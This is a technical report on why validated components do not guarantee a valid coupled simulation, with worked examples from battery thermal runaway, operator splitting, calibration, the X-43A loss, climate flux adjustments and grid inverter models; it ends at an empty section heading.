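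Even a perfect energy balance wouldn't be enough to show that the battery pack is safe. A charged cell stores a lot of chemical energy, and a model that releases all of it as heat is still passive. A simulation can also account for every joule but put the heat in the wrong cell. The charging controller has to keep each cell below 60 °C, so engineers need a bound on the error in each cell's temperature, which an energy inequality doesn't provide.

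## Splitting chemistry from heat flow

Reactions heat a battery cell and heat flow cools it, and the temperature a program computes depends on how it combines the two. Many programs use operator splitting, which simulates the reactions for one time step with no heat escaping, then simulates the heat flow over the same length of time with no reactions. The computed temperature can be wrong even when each half of the calculation is exact.

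### Why programs separate the two

Chemistry is usually stiff, meaning some reactions run far faster than the changes an engineer wants to follow. A solver that computes each new value directly from the old ones becomes unstable unless its time steps are short enough for the fastest reaction. Implicit solvers, which solve a set of equations for the new values, can take longer steps. But Wu, Ma and Ihme (2017) note in *Efficient time stepping for reactive turbulent simulations with stiff chemistry* that the computation required by the usual implicit solvers grows with the cube of the number of chemical species.

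Reactions link all the species at one point, while heat flow and diffusion link each point to its neighbours. Splitting uses this difference to solve the two separately. With 88 species on a mesh of 1,000 points, solving everything together means handling 88,000 coupled unknowns. After splitting, the chemistry becomes 1,000 separate problems with 88 unknowns each, which can run in parallel. Cuoci and Frassoldati's *Accelerated simulations of 1D laminar flames with detailed chemistry via operator-splitting* describes fully coupled solvers as increasingly impractical when the chemistry is large, even for one-dimensional flames. *ChemGen* (2025), which presents a tool for generating chemistry code, adds that putting the reaction rates straight into a flow solver can make it unstable.

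### A cell that heats itself

Nikolay Semenov helped to develop the theory of thermal explosions in the 1930s. His model treats a reacting body as having one temperature throughout:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=d\,e^{q}-q.$$

The variable $q$ is the temperature above the surroundings, scaled so that each one-unit rise multiplies the reaction rate by $e$ (about 2.7). For a reaction with an activation energy of 130 kilojoules per mole and surroundings at 77 °C, one unit is about 8 °C. The unit of time is the cooling time, in which a body without reactions would lose 63% of its excess temperature. The number $d$ is the ratio of heating to cooling. The model assumes the reactants never run out.

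At a steady temperature, heating equals cooling, so $d=q\,e^{-q}$. The largest value of $q\,e^{-q}$ is $1/e$, or 0.368, at $q=1$. If $d$ is above that value, heating exceeds cooling at every temperature and the cell runs away. At $d=0.36$, a cell that starts cold settles at $q=0.81$. If heat transfer is 5% lower, $d$ becomes 0.379 and the same cell runs away.

Now split the equation with a step of $H$, chemistry first. Both halves have exact solutions:

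$$\hat q=-\ln\left(e^{-q_n}-dH\right),\qquad q_{n+1}=e^{-H}\,\hat q.$$

Any error therefore comes from the splitting. With $d=0.36$, $H=0.5$ and a start at the true steady temperature, the chemistry raises $q$ from 0.806 to 1.322 and the heat flow lowers it to 0.802. The temperature keeps drifting down over the following steps until, in each step, $q$ is near 1.09 after the chemistry, about 2 °C too high, and near 0.66 after the heat flow, about 1 °C too low.

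The threshold moves as well. When the cycle repeats, each step starts from $e^{-H}\hat q$, so

$$dH=\exp\left(-e^{-H}\hat q\right)-\exp\left(-\hat q\right).$$

The right-hand side is largest at $\hat q=H/(1-e^{-H})$. The largest $d$ for which the simulated cell can settle is therefore

$$d_{\max}=\exp\left(-\frac{H}{e^{H}-1}\right)\frac{1-e^{-H}}{H}.$$

This gives 0.364 at $H=0.5$ and 0.353 at $H=1$. With the longer step, the simulated cell runs away at $d=0.36$, although the real one would be safe.

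A small change to the program reverses the direction of the error. Suppose the chemistry half computes the reaction rate once, at the starting temperature, and adds a full step of heat at that rate before cooling begins. The threshold becomes $(e^{H}-1)/(eH)$, which is 0.477 at $H=0.5$. At $d=0.379$, where a real cell runs away, this program shows a cell cycling between 0.47 and 0.77 without running away. Part of the error now comes from the chemistry solver rather than the splitting, but someone looking at the output would see only the total.

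### The commutator

Splitting is exact if the order of the two processes makes no difference. For the cell, the order matters. Starting from 0.806 with $H=0.5$, reacting and then cooling gives 0.802, while cooling and then reacting gives 0.836.

Speth, Green and colleagues (2013), in *Balanced Splitting and Rebalanced Splitting*, work out the error for two linear processes with matrices $A$ and $B$. Running $A$ alone for a time $H$ multiplies the state by $e^{AH}$. Running $A$ and then $B$ gives

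$$e^{BH}e^{AH}=I+(A+B)H+\tfrac12\left(A^2+B^2+2BA\right)H^2+\cdots$$

The exact result has $AB+BA$ in place of $2BA$, so each step makes an error of

$$\tfrac12\,(BA-AB)\,H^2.$$

The difference $BA-AB$ is the commutator. The total error over a run is proportional to $H$, as with held inputs. This scheme, the simplest, is called Lie splitting.

*Quasi-random splitting method for accurate and efficient multiphysics simulation* (2026) derives the commutators for a substance that diffuses and reacts while a flow carries it along. Flow and reaction commute, so their commutator is zero. The commutator of diffusion and reaction grows with the square of the gradient, so the error from splitting them is concentrated where values change steeply. In a battery pack, the steepest temperature change is likely to be between a burning cell and its neighbour.

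Strang splitting runs half a step of $A$, a full step of $B$ and another half step of $A$. The $H^2$ terms then cancel, leaving an error proportional to $H^3$ per step and $H^2$ overall. For the self-heating cell, with the cooling divided in two, the steady temperature is 0.847 for $H=0.5$ and 0.807 for $H=0.1$, against the correct 0.806. The threshold is no more accurate than with Lie splitting, because once the run has settled, both schemes go through the same cycle of heating and cooling, and Strang splitting only differs in recording the temperature halfway through the cooling. In both schemes the threshold is too low by a fraction of about $H^2/24$.

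Accuracy above second order would require either steps whose lengths are complex numbers or some steps backward in time, which make diffusion calculations unstable. Speth and colleagues think second order may be the practical limit for reactions with diffusion.

### Wrong steady states

Speth and colleagues, who include the mathematician Gilbert Strang, show that splitting can settle on a value that doesn't solve the original equation. Their simplest example is

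$$y'=(y+2)-\tfrac14y^4,$$

which has a steady state at $y=2$. Lie splitting settles at 1.36 with a step of 0.5 and at 1.82 with a step of 0.1. Strang splitting gives 2.31 and 2.01. Nothing in the output looks unfinished, because the values have stopped changing from one step to the next.

Their remedy, balanced splitting, moves a constant from one process to the other before each step. If $T$ is the rate of change due to transport and $R$ the rate due to reactions, the program computes

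$$c_n=\tfrac12\left[R(y_n)-T(y_n)\right]$$

and then splits the equation into $T+c_n$ and $R-c_n$. The sum is unchanged. At the steady state of the self-heating cell, $R=0.806$ and $T=-0.806$, so $c_n=0.806$ and both halves stand still. The split calculation then has a steady state exactly when the original equation does, whatever the step.

Balancing can make a calculation unstable, although it seems to have no drawback in one-variable problems. For two decaying processes, the simple version fails at long steps if the process in the middle of the step is more than three times as fast as the other, and a stiff reaction can easily exceed that ratio. Speth and colleagues therefore also propose rebalanced splitting, which computes the constant from average rates over the previous step. It did better in their experiments, but they could not prove it stable in general, and it failed in some cases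 with strong oscillations.

They tested all three schemes on a model flame held between two opposed jets and described by a single variable that runs from 0 in the unburned gas to 1 in the burned gas. Strang splitting was stable at every step length they tried, from 0.001 to 0.05, but produced significant errors both before the flame became steady and in the steady flame itself. At a step of 0.005, simple balancing made the solution jump between two states on either side of the correct one, and longer steps made it unstable. Rebalancing allowed substantially longer steps before it too became unstable. When stable, each balanced scheme was more accurate than Strang splitting throughout the run. They advise returning to Strang splitting if instability appears.

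Wu and colleagues found a simpler choice, $c_n=-T(y_n)$. It holds the transport rate constant at its current value while the chemistry runs, much as a co-simulation unit holds an input between exchanges. In their linear analysis, this scheme is stable for every step length. They tested it on a stirred reactor, a vessel in which fresh gas continually mixes with burning gas. Ignition occurs when the ratio of the gas's time in the vessel to its reaction time exceeds 832.84, and extinction when the ratio drops below 15.90. At 833.0 and 15.89, just past those limits, Strang splitting produced ignition and extinction too early, while the balanced schemes followed the reference solution.

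Unlike early ignition, early extinction is an error on the unsafe side, because the model puts a fire out too soon. *Analysis of operator splitting errors for near-limit flame simulations* (2017) reports that Strang splitting can also delay ignition when the incoming gas contains extra hydrogen atoms. In the same study, balanced splitting produced significant errors in oscillating cool flames, where Strang splitting worked well. A method that solved reaction and mixing together handled all these cases.

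Recent work still relies on conventional splitting. *Split-and-Learn* (2026), which simulates reactions in marine sediment, makes a single first-order pass per step and updates the sediment's porosity only afterwards. *Operator splitting for exploiting linear-rate closure in solving infinite ODE hierarchies* (2026) looks for a steady state by repeating the Strang step until the result stops changing. The warning from Speth and colleagues applies most directly to this approach. The paper also reduces the time-step error by combining runs with different numbers of steps. The same method works for the self-heating cell, where four-thirds of the threshold at $H=0.5$ minus one-third of the threshold at $H=1$ gives 0.3677, within 0.05% of the correct value.

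### Lost accuracy in stiff problems

The error formulas above assume that the time step is short compared with the timescale of every process, which is usually not true in stiff problems. Sportisse (2000), in *An Analysis of Operator Splitting Techniques in the Stiff Case*, points out that the purpose of an implicit solver is to take steps much longer than the timescales of the fastest reactions.

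Suppose a fast reaction removes a substance at a rate of 1,000 per second times its concentration, while transport adds 1 unit per second. The correct steady concentration is 0.001. With a step of 0.1 seconds, Lie splitting gives almost zero if the chemistry comes last and 0.1, a hundred times the correct value, if the transport comes last. Strang splitting that ends with half a step of transport gives 0.05. Reducing the step to 0.01 seconds lowers this to 0.005, so the error shrinks by a factor of about 12 rather than the 100 expected from a second-order method.

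Sportisse concludes that the stiff process should always come last, because it removes the imbalance that transport has just created. Wu and colleagues nevertheless begin and end their Strang step with transport, so that the chemistry, which takes the most computation, runs once per step instead of twice. This conflicts with Sportisse's conclusion less than it seems to, because sound waves limit Wu and colleagues to very short steps, at which most of their reactions are no longer stiff. That justification would not apply to a battery simulation with long steps.

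Boundaries cause a similar loss of accuracy. *Convergence of a Low-Rank Strang Splitting for Stiff Matrix Differential Equations* (2026) describes this as well known, and *Splitting methods for nonlinear Schrödinger equation without order reduction* (2026) traces it to the boundary values used in the intermediate calculations. For instance, if coolant holds a cell's wall at a fixed temperature, the reaction half-step still heats the wall, so the heat-flow calculation starts with the wall at the wrong temperature. Error estimates can then be too low. If an engineer uses step doubling and assumes second-order accuracy when the real order is one, the estimate will be a third of the true error.

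### From the model cell to the battery pack

In a real pack, several models determine $d$. The chemistry supplies the reaction heat. The review *Engineering Strategies to Suppress Thermal Runaway Propagation in Lithium‐Ion Battery* explains that the ordinary formula for a battery's heat leaves out the side reactions that dominate during runaway, so modellers add reaction rates that rise steeply with temperature. *Modelling, Simulation and Validation of thermal propagation for 3D discretized battery cells* joins such reactions to an electrical circuit and a network of thermal resistances.

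Short-circuit current also heats the cell. If this heat alone would keep the cell $s$ units above its surroundings, the equation becomes $dq/dt=d\,e^q-q+s$, which is equivalent to the original model with $d$ multiplied by $e^s$. At $d=0.36$, an $s$ of 0.022 (less than 0.2 °C) is enough to cause runaway, while at $d=0.1$ it takes about 10 °C.

Contact resistance is the resistance to heat passing between touching surfaces. When it is low, heat leaves the failing cell more easily but warms its neighbour, which typically begins to fail when its surface passes 130 to 150 °C, according to *Advanced Technologies for Characterizing and Detecting Battery Thermal Failure*. Gas and swelling change this resistance during the reactions. Gas inside a soft cell insulates it, while outside pressure pushes the layers back together.

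Engineers can find a pack's threshold for thermal runaway without stepping through time. *A finite element-based eigenvalue analysis for predicting thermal runaway* (2026) computes a number whose sign shows whether runaway will begin in packs of complicated shape. The paper describes the method as validated, but it was compared with analytical solutions, which is numerical verification in this report's terms. The method avoids splitting error but still needs the right heat-transfer values.

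Those values probably matter more than the splitting does. In Semenov's model, a time step one tenth as long as the cooling time lowers the threshold by only 0.04%. The step would have to be longer than the cooling time to shift the threshold as much as a 5% error in heat transfer does.

### How well runaway models match experiments

Kitagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling of Thermal Runaway Propagation in Li-Ion Battery Cells*, modelled a test with three 25 ampere-hour cells clamped side by side between steel plates, with no insulation between the cells. A 400-watt heater drove the first cell into runaway after about 100 seconds, and the middle cell followed at about 300. The simulated times and peak temperatures matched the measurements well. But the thermal conductivity between cells, the heat lost to the air and the heat lost by radiation were unknown, so the researchers chose the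 values that best reproduced the temperatures in this same test, which they had run only once. The match is therefore weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would be.

They then ran 400 simulations, varying four cell properties according to the scatter among three laboratory measurements of each. The middle cell escaped runaway in about 3% of the simulations and the end cell in 25%. The end cell's peak temperature ranged from 140 to 450 °C. Small uncertainties about each cell thus added up along the row until the model could no longer predict whether the last cell would burn. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the simulations did not vary the conductivity between cells, which Kitagawa and colleagues note changes with bolt tightness and slight misalignment.

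Weber, Schuhmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the effect of gas generation on heat transfer during thermal runaway*, give measured and simulated times for thermal runaway to spread from one battery cell to another in seven tests. In each test, they placed two 12 ampere-hour pouch cells, which have soft walls, inside a pressure vessel and heated one until it went into thermal runaway. Their model combines ten reactions with three-dimensional heat flow and treats the gas in a swollen cell as an extra thermal resistance.

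| Barrier between cells | Clamping force (N) | Measured delay (s) | Simulated delay (s) | Fitted gas resistance after venting (m²K/W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 18.1 | 16.6 | 0.056 |
| rigid mica, 0.2 mm | 50 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 0.056 |
| compressible mica, 1 mm | 50 | 32.9 | 48.2 | 0.056 |
| rigid mica, 1 mm | 50 | 37.2 | 41.0 | 0.056 |
| rigid mica, 1 mm | 450 | 25.7 | 23.6 | 0.022 |
| rigid mica, 1 mm | 1,170 | 21.6 | 17.9 | 0.014 |
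| rigid mica, 1 mm | 2,150 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 0.009 |

Weber and colleagues could not measure the gas resistance directly, so they fitted its values before and after venting, and the amount of gas that bursts the pouch, to the first four tests. Just before venting, the fitted resistance was about 0.17, more than 30 times that of the cell's own layers. A model that left out the swelling would badly mispredict how heat crosses the cell.

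The fit used venting times and temperature differences across the first cell, not the delays in the table, so the simulated delays are a fairer test than the match in the three-cell study. In the three of the first four tests that had rigid barriers or none, the simulated delays were within about 10% of the measurements. In the test with the compressible barrier, the simulation overestimated the delay by 15 seconds, an error on the unsafe side. Weber and colleagues think the failing cell squeezed the barrier and made it a poorer insulator, an effect their model doesn't include.

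After the gas resistances were refitted for the three tests with stronger clamping, the simulated delays were 8 to 17% too short, but the trend was right. The resistance after venting had to fall to about a sixth of its original value as the force rose. Since the model has no equation linking that resistance to the force, an engineer who clamped the cells differently would have to interpolate between fitted values or run another test.

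## Why validated parts do not make a validated whole

Engineers usually validate a complex model from the bottom up. For a battery pack, they might test samples of electrode material, then a single cell, then a few cells clamped together, and finally complete packs. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) describes this hierarchy as a pyramid. Experiments at the bottom involve one or two models each. They are fairly cheap and easy to control, so there are many of them, and when a prediction misses, the engineers know which model caused the error. Higher up, each experiment costs more and is harder to control and measure, so the data become scarcer and less certain.

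A pack also has more conditions to test than a material sample. Nine tests cover every combination of three temperatures and three states of charge for a sample. If ten conditions matter for a pack, with three settings each, there are 59,049 combinations, and each runaway test destroys a pack. One success shows with 95% confidence only that the pack fails less than 95% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 successes in a row.

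Oliver and colleagues consider tests near the top of the hierarchy to be poor for fitting parameters, because many models contribute to each measurement, but critical for checking how the models work together. There is therefore least evidence at the level where coupling matters most.

If a component's behaviour depends on a variable that barely changes in simple tests, a model that omits the variable will still pass them. In the pouch-cell experiments of Weber and colleagues, behaviour depended on clamping force, but someone who had tested at only one force would have had no reason to include it in the model.

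### How small errors grow in a loop

Suppose a pack's heat unit produces 2 extra watts for every degree of warming, and its thermal unit warms by 0.45 degrees for every extra watt. Multiplying the two gives a loop gain of 0.9. One degree of warming leads to another 0.9 of a degree, which leads to another 0.81, and so on. If an outside disturbance would warm the pack by 1 degree without this loop, the total warming is

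$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10\ \text{degrees}.$$

Now suppose the real gains are slightly higher than the modelled ones:

| Error in the two gains | True loop gain | Final warming (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.900 | 10.0 |
| one is 2% higher | 0.918 | 12.2 |
| both are 2% higher | 0.936 | 15.7 |
| both are 5.5% higher | 1.002 | no limit |

Both units could pass a validation test with a 2% tolerance, and the real pack would still warm by 57% more than the model predicts. In general, a small percentage error in the loop gain $G$ causes a percentage error in the result that is $G/(1-G)$ times as large. This factor is 9 for a loop gain of 0.9 and 0.11 for a gain of 0.1. The accuracy a unit needs therefore depends on what it will be connected to, which its supplier may not know.

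In bench tests, the engineer usually cuts the loop by setting either the temperature or the heat and measuring the other. These tests give both gains but never show the amplification. A test of the joined system would show it, since 15.7 degrees is easy to tell from 10.

Coupling can also make errors smaller. If warming triggers stronger cooling, the loop opposes the disturbance. With a loop gain of −0.9, the same 2% errors in both gains change the final temperature by less than 2%. But a correction that arrives half an oscillation late pushes in the wrong direction, and if it is larger than the motion it was meant to oppose, the oscillation grows. Control engineers therefore calculate a gain margin, the factor by which the loop gain could rise before oscillations start to grow.

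### The loss of the X-43A

The X-43A was an unpiloted hypersonic test aircraft about 3.7 metres long. On 2 June 2001, NASA dropped the first one from a B-52 bomber over the Pacific, attached to the nose of a modified Pegasus rocket meant to accelerate it to about seven times the speed of sound. The rocket fired five seconds later. At about 11.5 seconds it began rolling from side to side 2.5 times a second, in growing swings. The motor that turned the rudder stalled at 13 seconds, a fin broke off half a second later, and safety officers destroyed the rocket at 48.6 seconds.

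The rocket's autopilot worked in a loop in which it read the motion sensors and commanded the fins, and the air pushing on the fins changed the motion. According to the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), preflight analysis predicted a gain margin of 8 decibels for rolling, meaning that the loop gain could rise by a factor of 2.5 before the rocket became unstable. The requirement was 6 decibels, a factor of 2. After the board corrected the models, the calculated margin was below 2 decibels, a factor of less than 1.26.

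The corrected models still predicted a stable flight. The investigators reproduced the loss only when they included all the modelling inaccuracies and also varied the models' parameters within their uncertainty (NASA, 2003). NASA announced that no single factor had caused the accident.

The board examined 613 possible faults and found that 11 had contributed and three more might have. Several concerned aerodynamics. Engineers had made an error transferring wind-tunnel data to the model, misinterpreted other wind-tunnel results because they had too few, and not modelled how the heat shielding changed the rocket's outer shape. Other faults concerned the motors and linkages that moved the fins.

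*Tests and Techniques for Characterizing and Modeling X-43A Electromechanical Actuators* (Lin, Baumann and colleagues, 2008) explains how testing the motor alone can mislead. A sensor inside each motor unit measures the unit's position, and the controller corrects any difference from the commanded angle. But the arm and linkages between the motor unit and the fin bend under load. Tests after the accident found that up to 88% of the bending in the rocket's fin system occurred beyond the sensor, so the sensor could read the correct angle while the fin was at a different one.

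The model engineers used to check stability before the flight left out this bending and the effect of load. They also had a more detailed model that included bending, though with incorrect values, but they hadn't used it for the stability analysis. Correcting the fin system changed the gain by 3.5 decibels when the rocket began to lose stability. Subtracting all of that from the predicted margin would leave 4.5 decibels, which is below the requirement but enough for stability. Errors in decibels add because the underlying factors multiply, as in the battery loop.

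The X-43A is strong evidence that modest errors can combine into a failure, but its parts were not faultless. More careful checks of them could have caught the wind-tunnel error. Some of the models came from earlier Pegasus flights, in which the rocket passed the speed of sound at a greater height. The X-43A flight passed it in denser air, where the pressure from its motion was about 650 pounds per square foot instead of a typical 300, so the earlier flights were weak evidence for this one.

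For the next flight, the team updated the models using 11 new rounds of wind-tunnel tests. It also added a second motor to each fin and removed about 1.5 tonnes of propellant, so the rocket could start higher and put less load on the fins. The flight succeeded on 27 March 2004. But *A Chief Engineer's View of the NASA X-43A Scramjet Flight Test* (Marshall, Corpening and Sherrill) reports that the aircraft took longer than predicted to reach its test angle after separating from the rocket. The model's uncertainty ranges had left out uncertainty in the force that tips the nose up or down. The aircraft still reached the required angle in time for the engine test. Because the team had improved both the models and the physical margins, the success doesn't show how much each contributed.

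### Parameters that absorb errors

Calibration, the fitting of a model's parameters to measurements, can hide an error in one part of a model by introducing an offsetting error in another. Suppose a battery pack produces 100 watts of heat and its coolant removes 5 watts for each degree of temperature difference between them, so the pack settles 20 degrees above the coolant. If the cell model gives only 90 watts, the predicted rise is 18 degrees. An engineer who adjusts the cooling figure to match the measured temperature will lower it to 4.5 watts per degree, which brings the prediction to the correct 20 degrees. If a better cell model later gives the correct 100 watts, the predicted rise becomes 22.2 degrees, so correcting one part makes the whole model less accurate.

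In 2001, the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed including the model's own error in the calibration. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes each measurement $z_i$ as

$$z_i=\eta(x_i,\theta)+\delta(x_i)+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the model's prediction under conditions $x_i$ with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is measurement error. The model discrepancy, $\delta$, is the difference between reality and the model when the parameters have their best values. Ordinary calibration leaves $\delta$ out, so the fitted parameters shift to compensate for the discrepancy.

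O'Hagan illustrates the consequences with a machine that turns effort $x$ into work, an example he studied with Brynjarsdóttir. The model is a straight line, $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency without losses. The true $\beta$ is 0.65, but friction reduces the actual work to $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. Fitting the straight line to measurements gives these estimates of $\beta$, with their calculated uncertainty in parentheses:

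| Range of effort | 11 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.565 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.533 (0.023) | 0.528 (0.007) | 0.529 |

More data shrink the stated uncertainty around a wrong estimate. With 91 measurements at efforts between 2 and 6, the estimate misses the true value by 17 times its stated uncertainty. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts measured, so a value fitted in one assembly can fail in another. As measurements from the lowest range accumulate, the estimate approaches 0.605, which predicts 3.63 units of work at an effort of 6, while the real machine delivers 3.00.

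Adding $\delta$ only partly solves the problem. Kennedy and O'Hagan described $\delta$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown smooth curve. In the machine example, this predicts well within the range of the measurements, and more data improve the predictions. The range of plausible values for $\beta$ also becomes much wider, which better reflects the uncertainty, but it still does not include 0.65. Far outside the measured range, the data contain no information about $\delta$, and the prediction returns to the straight line.

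$\theta$ and $\delta$ are confounded. For any proposed efficiency, some discrepancy curve makes the model match reality exactly, so even unlimited measurements can't separate the two. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) concludes that prior knowledge has to constrain at least one of them. For the machine, O'Hagan suggests adding the knowledge that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort increases. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) likewise treats real information about the discrepancy as essential for extrapolation.

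*Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration vary smoothly with conditions instead of scattering at random. Looking for such a pattern would not have exposed the faulty cooling figure above, because the fit left no error.

### Ocean and atmosphere models

Climate modellers met a similar problem when they began coupling atmosphere and ocean models. They had tested the atmosphere models with the sea surface fixed at observed temperatures, so an error in the heat flowing into the sea could not warm or cool it. They had tested the ocean models similarly, using observed conditions at the surface.

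Once the ocean and atmosphere models were coupled, errors in the heat flow between them changed the sea temperature, which changed the air above it, and the simulated climate drifted away from the real one. For example, an error that added 5 watts per square metre to the ocean would warm its top 50 metres by about 0.8 °C in the first year if none of the heat escaped.

From the 1980s, many groups stopped the drift with flux adjustments. For each place and season, they added a fixed correction to the heat and fresh water passing between the two models to keep the simulated climate close to the observed one. In some regions, the heat corrections were tens of watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which many of these simulations were meant to study, adds about 4 watts per square metre on average.

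A flux adjustment is in effect a discrepancy term placed at the interface. Modellers could fit it to the present climate, but they could not check whether the same correction would be right in a warmer one. Around 2000, improved models such as the UK Met Office's HadCM3 ran for centuries with little drift and no adjustments, and within a few years most groups had stopped using flux adjustments. That removed one questionable assumption, but a model that produces a steady climate can still contain errors that cancel. Modellers still tune uncertain parameters, such as those for clouds, to keep the coupled model's energy in balance.

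### Predicting what nobody has measured

A discrepancy term added to a model's output corrects only that output. If engineers measure the temperature of a battery's case, they can learn how far the model is off for the case, but not for the hottest cell inside. Oliver and colleagues propose putting the error term inside the model, at the point where the doubtful component enters:

$$\mathcal R(u,\tau_m+\epsilon;r)=0,\qquad y=\mathcal Y(u,\tau_m+\epsilon;r),\qquad q=\mathcal Q(u,\tau_m+\epsilon;r).$$

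$\mathcal R$ stands for theory that nobody doubts, such as conservation of energy. The state of the system is $u$, and $r$ describes the conditions. The component model $\tau_m$, for example of the heat passing between cells, is less reliable, and $\epsilon$ is its error. The function $\mathcal Y$ gives the measured quantity $y$, here the case temperature, and $\mathcal Q$ gives the quantity to predict, $q$, here the temperature of the hottest cell. Since the same $\epsilon$ affects both $y$ and $q$, measurements of $y$ provide information about the error in $q$.

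Engineers can use a model to predict something they have never measured only if the underlying theory holds in the new situation and each doubtful component stays within the range where it has been tested. The system as a whole can be new. For example, a model of how steel stretches depends on the local strain and temperature, so engineers can use it for a building of a new shape if the strains and temperatures stay within the tested range. The measurements must also have tested whatever the prediction is sensitive to. Suppose engineers test a battery model by measuring the temperature of the case, then use it to predict the temperature of the hottest cell. If the cell's temperature depends strongly on a reaction rate that hardly affects the case, a good match at the case does not support the prediction.

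Finally, the engineers need an explanation for the model's errors. Oliver and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated measurements of a mass on a spring and a damper. The damper warms up as it works, which changes its resistance, but the model keeps the resistance constant. The task is to predict the top speed of a mass of 5 from the motion of masses of 1 and 2.

When the modellers trust the model and fit it to the lighter mass, the errors look small, and the fitted spring stiffness is 2.95 against a true value of 3. But some measurements are so far from the predictions that, if the claimed uncertainty were right, a result at least that unlikely would occur at most about once in a million times. Oliver and colleagues therefore reject the model, even for the data used to fit it. If the modellers suspect the damper but don't know what is wrong with it, they can describe the errors statistically,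 but they have no reason to assume the same description would fit a heavier mass.

Oliver and colleagues then noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the damper should heat up less and its resistance should vary less. An error range fitted to a light mass should therefore be wide enough for a heavy one. They let the resistance vary in the model, fitted the variation to the mass of 1, and found that the model also covered the measurements for the mass of 2. When they refitted it to the mass of 2, the variation, as expected, fell, by 44%. The true top speed for the mass of 5 was well within the predicted range.

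The missing piece in this example is a coupling between motion and heat, and the method handled it without anyone modelling the damper's temperature, although somebody had to notice the warmth first. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect an unrecognised effect that matters for the prediction but not for the measurements. The method also needs data from more than one kind of assembly, because checking how the variation changes takes two masses.

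### Blind predictions

A blind prediction is a harder test, because modellers must commit to an answer before they see the result. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has organised several such challenges on how metal parts tear. In the second, 14 teams predicted the path of a crack and the force and displacement at which it would start, and three independent laboratories ran the experiments. Boyce and colleagues reported in 2016 that the teams' shortcomings included inconsistent boundary conditions, which describe how the test machine holds and pulls the part. Some of the tests also pulled the metal fast enough to heat it, which required a model that coupled heat to mechanics. Both problems involve connections, the first between the part and the machine and the second between heat and mechanics, though the teams also had trouble fitting material properties to limited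 data.

*The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge* reports that every team correctly predicted where the crack would start and the general path it would take, and that teams generally predicted deformation and failure better than in earlier rounds.

Another Sandia exercise, in 2014, tested whether teams with the same evidence would judge a model's predictions in the same way. Hu and Orient (2016), in *The 2014 Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem Statement*, describe giving participants measurements, models, computer code and a safety requirement to assess for storage tanks. Seven teams responded, and Sandia's *A Case Study in V&V and Decision Support* reports significant differences in the probability of failure they predicted. One team put it as high as 0.0034 and judged the tanks unsafe. Since every team had the same information, the spread reflects choices about how to combine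 the evidence. Two competent groups could therefore disagree about whether a coupled model supports a safety claim, even if they agree on every measurement.

### Grid models that do not match the power plants

A power grid study combines models of many plants. Solar farms, many wind farms and large batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose behaviour depends heavily on software settings. Each plant's model needs to contain the same settings as its equipment.

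The North American Electric Reliability Corporation oversees the reliability of the grid in the United States and Canada. Its *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) analyses ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. It reports that planning studies had not predicted the major events, and lists poor models and poor study practices as contributing causes.

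NERC asked plant owners for the settings in their equipment and compared them with the models, using data for 150 plants. The table shows how often the reported settings matched the owner's model file and the model used in studies of the whole interconnected grid:

| Setting | Match with owner's model file | Match with grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Response to grid frequency, on or off | 87% | 87% |
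| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Frequency at which the low-frequency response begins | 42% | 35% |
| Frequency at which the high-frequency response begins | 40% | 33% |
| Voltage that triggers the low-voltage mode | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage that triggers the high-voltage mode | 52% | 37% |

The two sources of model data agreed with each other much better than with the equipment. For the two voltage settings, the model values that owners entered by hand matched their model files in 93% and 95% of cases. A reviewer who compared only those two sources would have found few discrepancies.

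These percentages include mismatches of any size, so some of the mismatches may make little difference in practice. Some of the reported equipment settings may also be wrong, because many owners didn't have the data at hand and relied on manufacturers or consultants to complete the forms. But an owner who doesn't know a plant's current settings can't tell whether an earlier validation still applies.

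Modelling errors that look minor for one plant can matter when many plants respond to the same fault. If a voltage dip makes one solar farm cut its output, the grid can usually make up the loss. If hundreds of farms have the same unmodelled setting, they may all cut their output together and make the disturbance worse. Validating more plants separately won't reveal this if the tests don't include such a dip.

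RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date* reports that only 7% of owners supply both a standard model and one specific to the manufacturer's equipment, as they are supposed to. NERC called for better models and studies in a 2025 alert, but its recommended actions were voluntary. The industry has also been revising a standard for validating generator models, and the final vote closed on 24 October 2025, according to MRO's *Risk 5 Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*.

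### What credibility standards ask about coupling

General standards for simulation list evidence for engineers to assess. NASA-STD-7009B, NASA's standard for models and simulations, covers numerical verification, validation, the origin of the data, uncertainty and how sensitive the results are to changes. In ASME V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices, the amount of evidence needed depends on the risk, which combines how much a decision relies on the model with how much harm a wrong decision could do. Neither standard lists coupling as a separate factor, so assessors have to raise it under headings such as validation and sensitivity.

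The European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated vehicles distinguish validation of the separate models, such as those for sensors, brakes and weather, from validation of combinations, such as the sensors together with their surroundings, and of the integrated simulation. A manufacturer that followed this approach could find an error that appears only when a simulated camera, a simulated road and a simulated car run together. The cost of track tests would still limit how many conditions it could check against a real car.

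## Learned components inside coupled models

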